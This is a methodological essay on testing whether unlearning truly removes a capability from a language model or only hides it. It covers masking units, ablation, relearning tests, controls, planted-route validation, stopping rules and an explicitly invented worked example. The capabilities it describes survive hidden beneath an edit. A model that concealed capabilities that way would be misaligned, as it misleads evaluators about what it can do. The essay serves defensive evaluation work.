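Some evidence suggests that unlearning creates masking units. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each neuron in a three-billion-parameter model pushed towards or against the forgotten answers. After most of the unlearning methods tested, the push against the answers had grown more than the push towards them had shrunk. These estimates are based on gradients, so they suggest which units to ablate but don't prove that ablating them would restore the answers. Sharma and Trivedi did restore part of an unlearned model's lost score by removing one component of its activity, while random vectors of the same size had no effect.

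A restoration test must check that the model favours right answers over wrong ones, because a repair can increase the model's output without recovering the capability. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to stop indicating whether one feature was present in their inputs, then tried two repairs. Restoring a single bias raised the AUC for detecting the feature from 0.505 to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed signal also increased the output, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly when the feature was absent.

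Copying activity from the original model into the edited one requires care because the copied activity may contain the answer. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method to test 12 unlearning methods on image-recognition networks that had forgotten one class of image. Most recovered the class, but so did a network retrained without it. In one dataset, the retrained network reached 96–100% accuracy on that class. Jang and colleagues conclude that the features survived from earlier pretraining. They may be right, but the original model's activity, which they amplified tenfold, could also have supplied the answer. Ablation avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing from the original model.

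### The retraining budget

A relearning test can fail to recover a capability for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that too low a learning rate recovers nothing, that too high a rate destroys the model, and that with one of the optimisers tested, no model recovered anything. The developer therefore needs a positive control, such as a model known to hide the capability, to show that the procedure can bring it back.

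The developer should also try several retraining settings and report the worst result. In the UNDO experiments, Lee and colleagues retrained each model for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the highest score at each point. Yang and colleagues took the highest score across three learning rates and tested only on facts absent from the retraining data.

Even then, a finding of slow relearning applies only to the procedures tested. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with identical outputs can relearn at different speeds, because the same function can be written with different weights. In the paper's experiments, this effect erased the measured advantage of a model trained on filtered data. A report on a relearning test should therefore state the data, number of training tokens,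 optimiser and learning rates, and shouldn't present the result as a guarantee against other procedures.

If retraining brings the capability back, knockouts become informative again because the score can drop again. The developer can then ablate the backups from step 2 in the retrained model. If this removes much more of the recovered score than ablating comparable random sets does, the backups are probably producing the recovered capability.

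### Controls

To control for general damage, the developer should compare each chosen set with random sets that are at similar depths and do similar damage, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small.

Another control is to test the abilities that the model should keep. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes edited models that recovered little after retraining because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Gulati and Wunder set limits on such damage in advance. An edit fails if it raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 10% on either the retained or the held-out records. It also fails if it changes the loss on retained records by more than a fifth of the amount that exact retraining changes the loss on deleted records.

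A search that finds no backup is informative only if it would probably have found one if it existed. To measure how likely that is, the developer can run the search on models with a known number of planted routes. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible starting point, a method for training transformers to follow a chosen internal design while preventing units outside that design from affecting the output. In principle, a developer could use this method to build models with one or more routes, each sufficient for the capability. Models with a single route would show how often the search reports a backup that isn't there.

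The number of planted models limits how precise this estimate can be. If a search finds every planted route in 27 of 30 models, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 73–98%. Even success in all 30 models would only support a sensitivity above about 90%. Planted routes may also be tidier than natural ones and so easier to find, which would make the estimate too high.

The same approach can validate other tests. Lee and colleagues checked their depth score, described earlier, on 30 models trained with the target facts and 30 trained without them. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971.

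### When to stop

Without a fixed rule for when to stop testing, a developer could continue until a test produces the result they want, or stop before one produces a result they don't want. The rule should cover the search for backups and the final verdict separately.

The search can end when two conditional screens in a row find no new unit above a set threshold. The second screen should preferably use a different replacement value. The developer should test this rule on the planted models first, because the yeast screen shows that a search can stop finding new cases after missing many. If the computing budget runs out before the rule is met, the result is inconclusive.

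Gulati and Wunder repeat each experiment with several random seeds and judge each model separately, so that one model's failure isn't missed in a good average. An unlearning setting passes only if every model meets every criterion, fails if every model fails, and is otherwise inconclusive. They judged the methods with a valid measure on only one combination of model and dataset, and no tested setting of three unlearning methods passed there.

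### A hypothetical case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to remove one specialist topic from a model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, 1,056 units in total. The developer writes 1,500 four-choice questions in English, using 500 for development and keeping two sets of 500 for final checks. The original model scores 70%, and its logit for the right answer is 2.4 higher than its average logit for the wrong ones. Three models never trained on the topic average 27%. With 500 questions, sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the developer sets the chance range at 23–31%.

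Using single ablations and a circuit search, the developer identifies a main route of six units, but removing them lowers the lead only to 2.0. The first conditional screen finds five backups and the second finds two more. The next two find none, so the search stops under the rule. The developer then tests all 4,950 pairs among the 100 highest-ranked remaining units, with the 13 known units still disabled, and finds nothing further. Ablating the 13 units lowers the lead to 0.3, while ablating matched random sets lowers it only to 1.9 on average. In a trial on 30 planted models, the same search found every route in 27.

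The developer now edits the model to unlearn the topic. The edited model scores 27% on the first set of final questions, and its general-knowledge score falls by 0.7 points, within the agreed limit of 1. But ablating one late attention head raises accuracy to 42% on the development questions and 40% on the final questions. Ablating matched random heads never raises accuracy above 30%. The edit fails the test because part of the capability remained in the model, masked by that head.

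The developer returns to the original model and tries a different edit. Since the first set of final questions has already influenced a decision, the developer uses the second set. The new model scores 28%. In step 4, the developer ablates all 1,056 units one at a time, as well as 4,950 pairs. A few of these ablations raise the development score just above 31%, as expected by chance, but none raises the score on the final questions above 31%.

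For the relearning test, the budget is 2 million tokens on the topic, at five learning rates and with three random seeds.

| Model | Highest score after retraining |
|---|---|
| Rejected first edit (positive control) | 67% |
| Second edit | 44% |
| Three never-trained models | 42%, 43% and 46% |

The procedure can recover a hidden capability, as the first row shows, but the second edit relearns no faster than models that never had one. Ablating the 13 mapped units in the retrained model lowers its score by 3 points, compared with 4 for matched random sets, so there is no sign that the old backups are supplying the recovered answers. The developer can now make this claim:

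> The edited model scored 28% on 500 unseen English multiple-choice questions, within the 23–31% range set in advance from models that never trained on the topic. Ablating each of its 1,056 attention heads and MLP blocks, and 4,950 pairs of them, did not restore the capability. The search for backups in the original model disabled up to 15 units together, and it found every planted backup route in 27 of 30 test models. After retraining on 2 million tokens at five learning rates, the edited model scored at most 44%, compared with 42–46% for models that never trained on the topic. The test could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points.

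This claim is much narrower than saying the capability is gone. It doesn't cover other languages, open-ended tasks or larger training budgets. The figure of 15 units also applies only to the sets the developer chose to test, which are a tiny fraction of all possible sets of that size.

### Whether ablation is necessary

Developers care about what a model does and how easily it relearns, so behavioural and relearning tests are sometimes enough. If an edited model relearns the capability quickly, the developer can reject the edit without ablating anything. A developer who can run only one test beyond ordinary questions should choose relearning, because it doesn't require knowing where in the network the capability is.

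Behavioural tests alone are too weak, as the bilingual model in the UNDO experiments showed. Relearning tests are stronger, but a broken model, a poor learning rate or an awkward scaling of the weights can make an edit look better than it is. Ablation has different weaknesses, so it can catch some of these errors. It can also show the developer which part of an edit failed, as it did with the masking head in the example. But a clean ablation result should never outweigh a failed relearning test.

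### Whether the units are the right ones

A harder objection is that people choose the units, and the real routes may not follow the boundaries of those units. Planted models don't solve this, because a search that finds routes made of attention heads may still miss routes made of scattered neurons.

The developer can reduce the risk by repeating the screens with another type of unit, such as neurons or learned features, and by planting routes of each type. Tests that replace all of a layer's activity, such as the depth score, don't require dividing the layer into units. Relearning tests don't depend on any choice of unit, so they are the main protection against routes that the screens miss. The ablation part of the claim should always name the type of unit, because "no backup found among attention heads and MLP blocks" is the strongest claim that a screen of those units can support.
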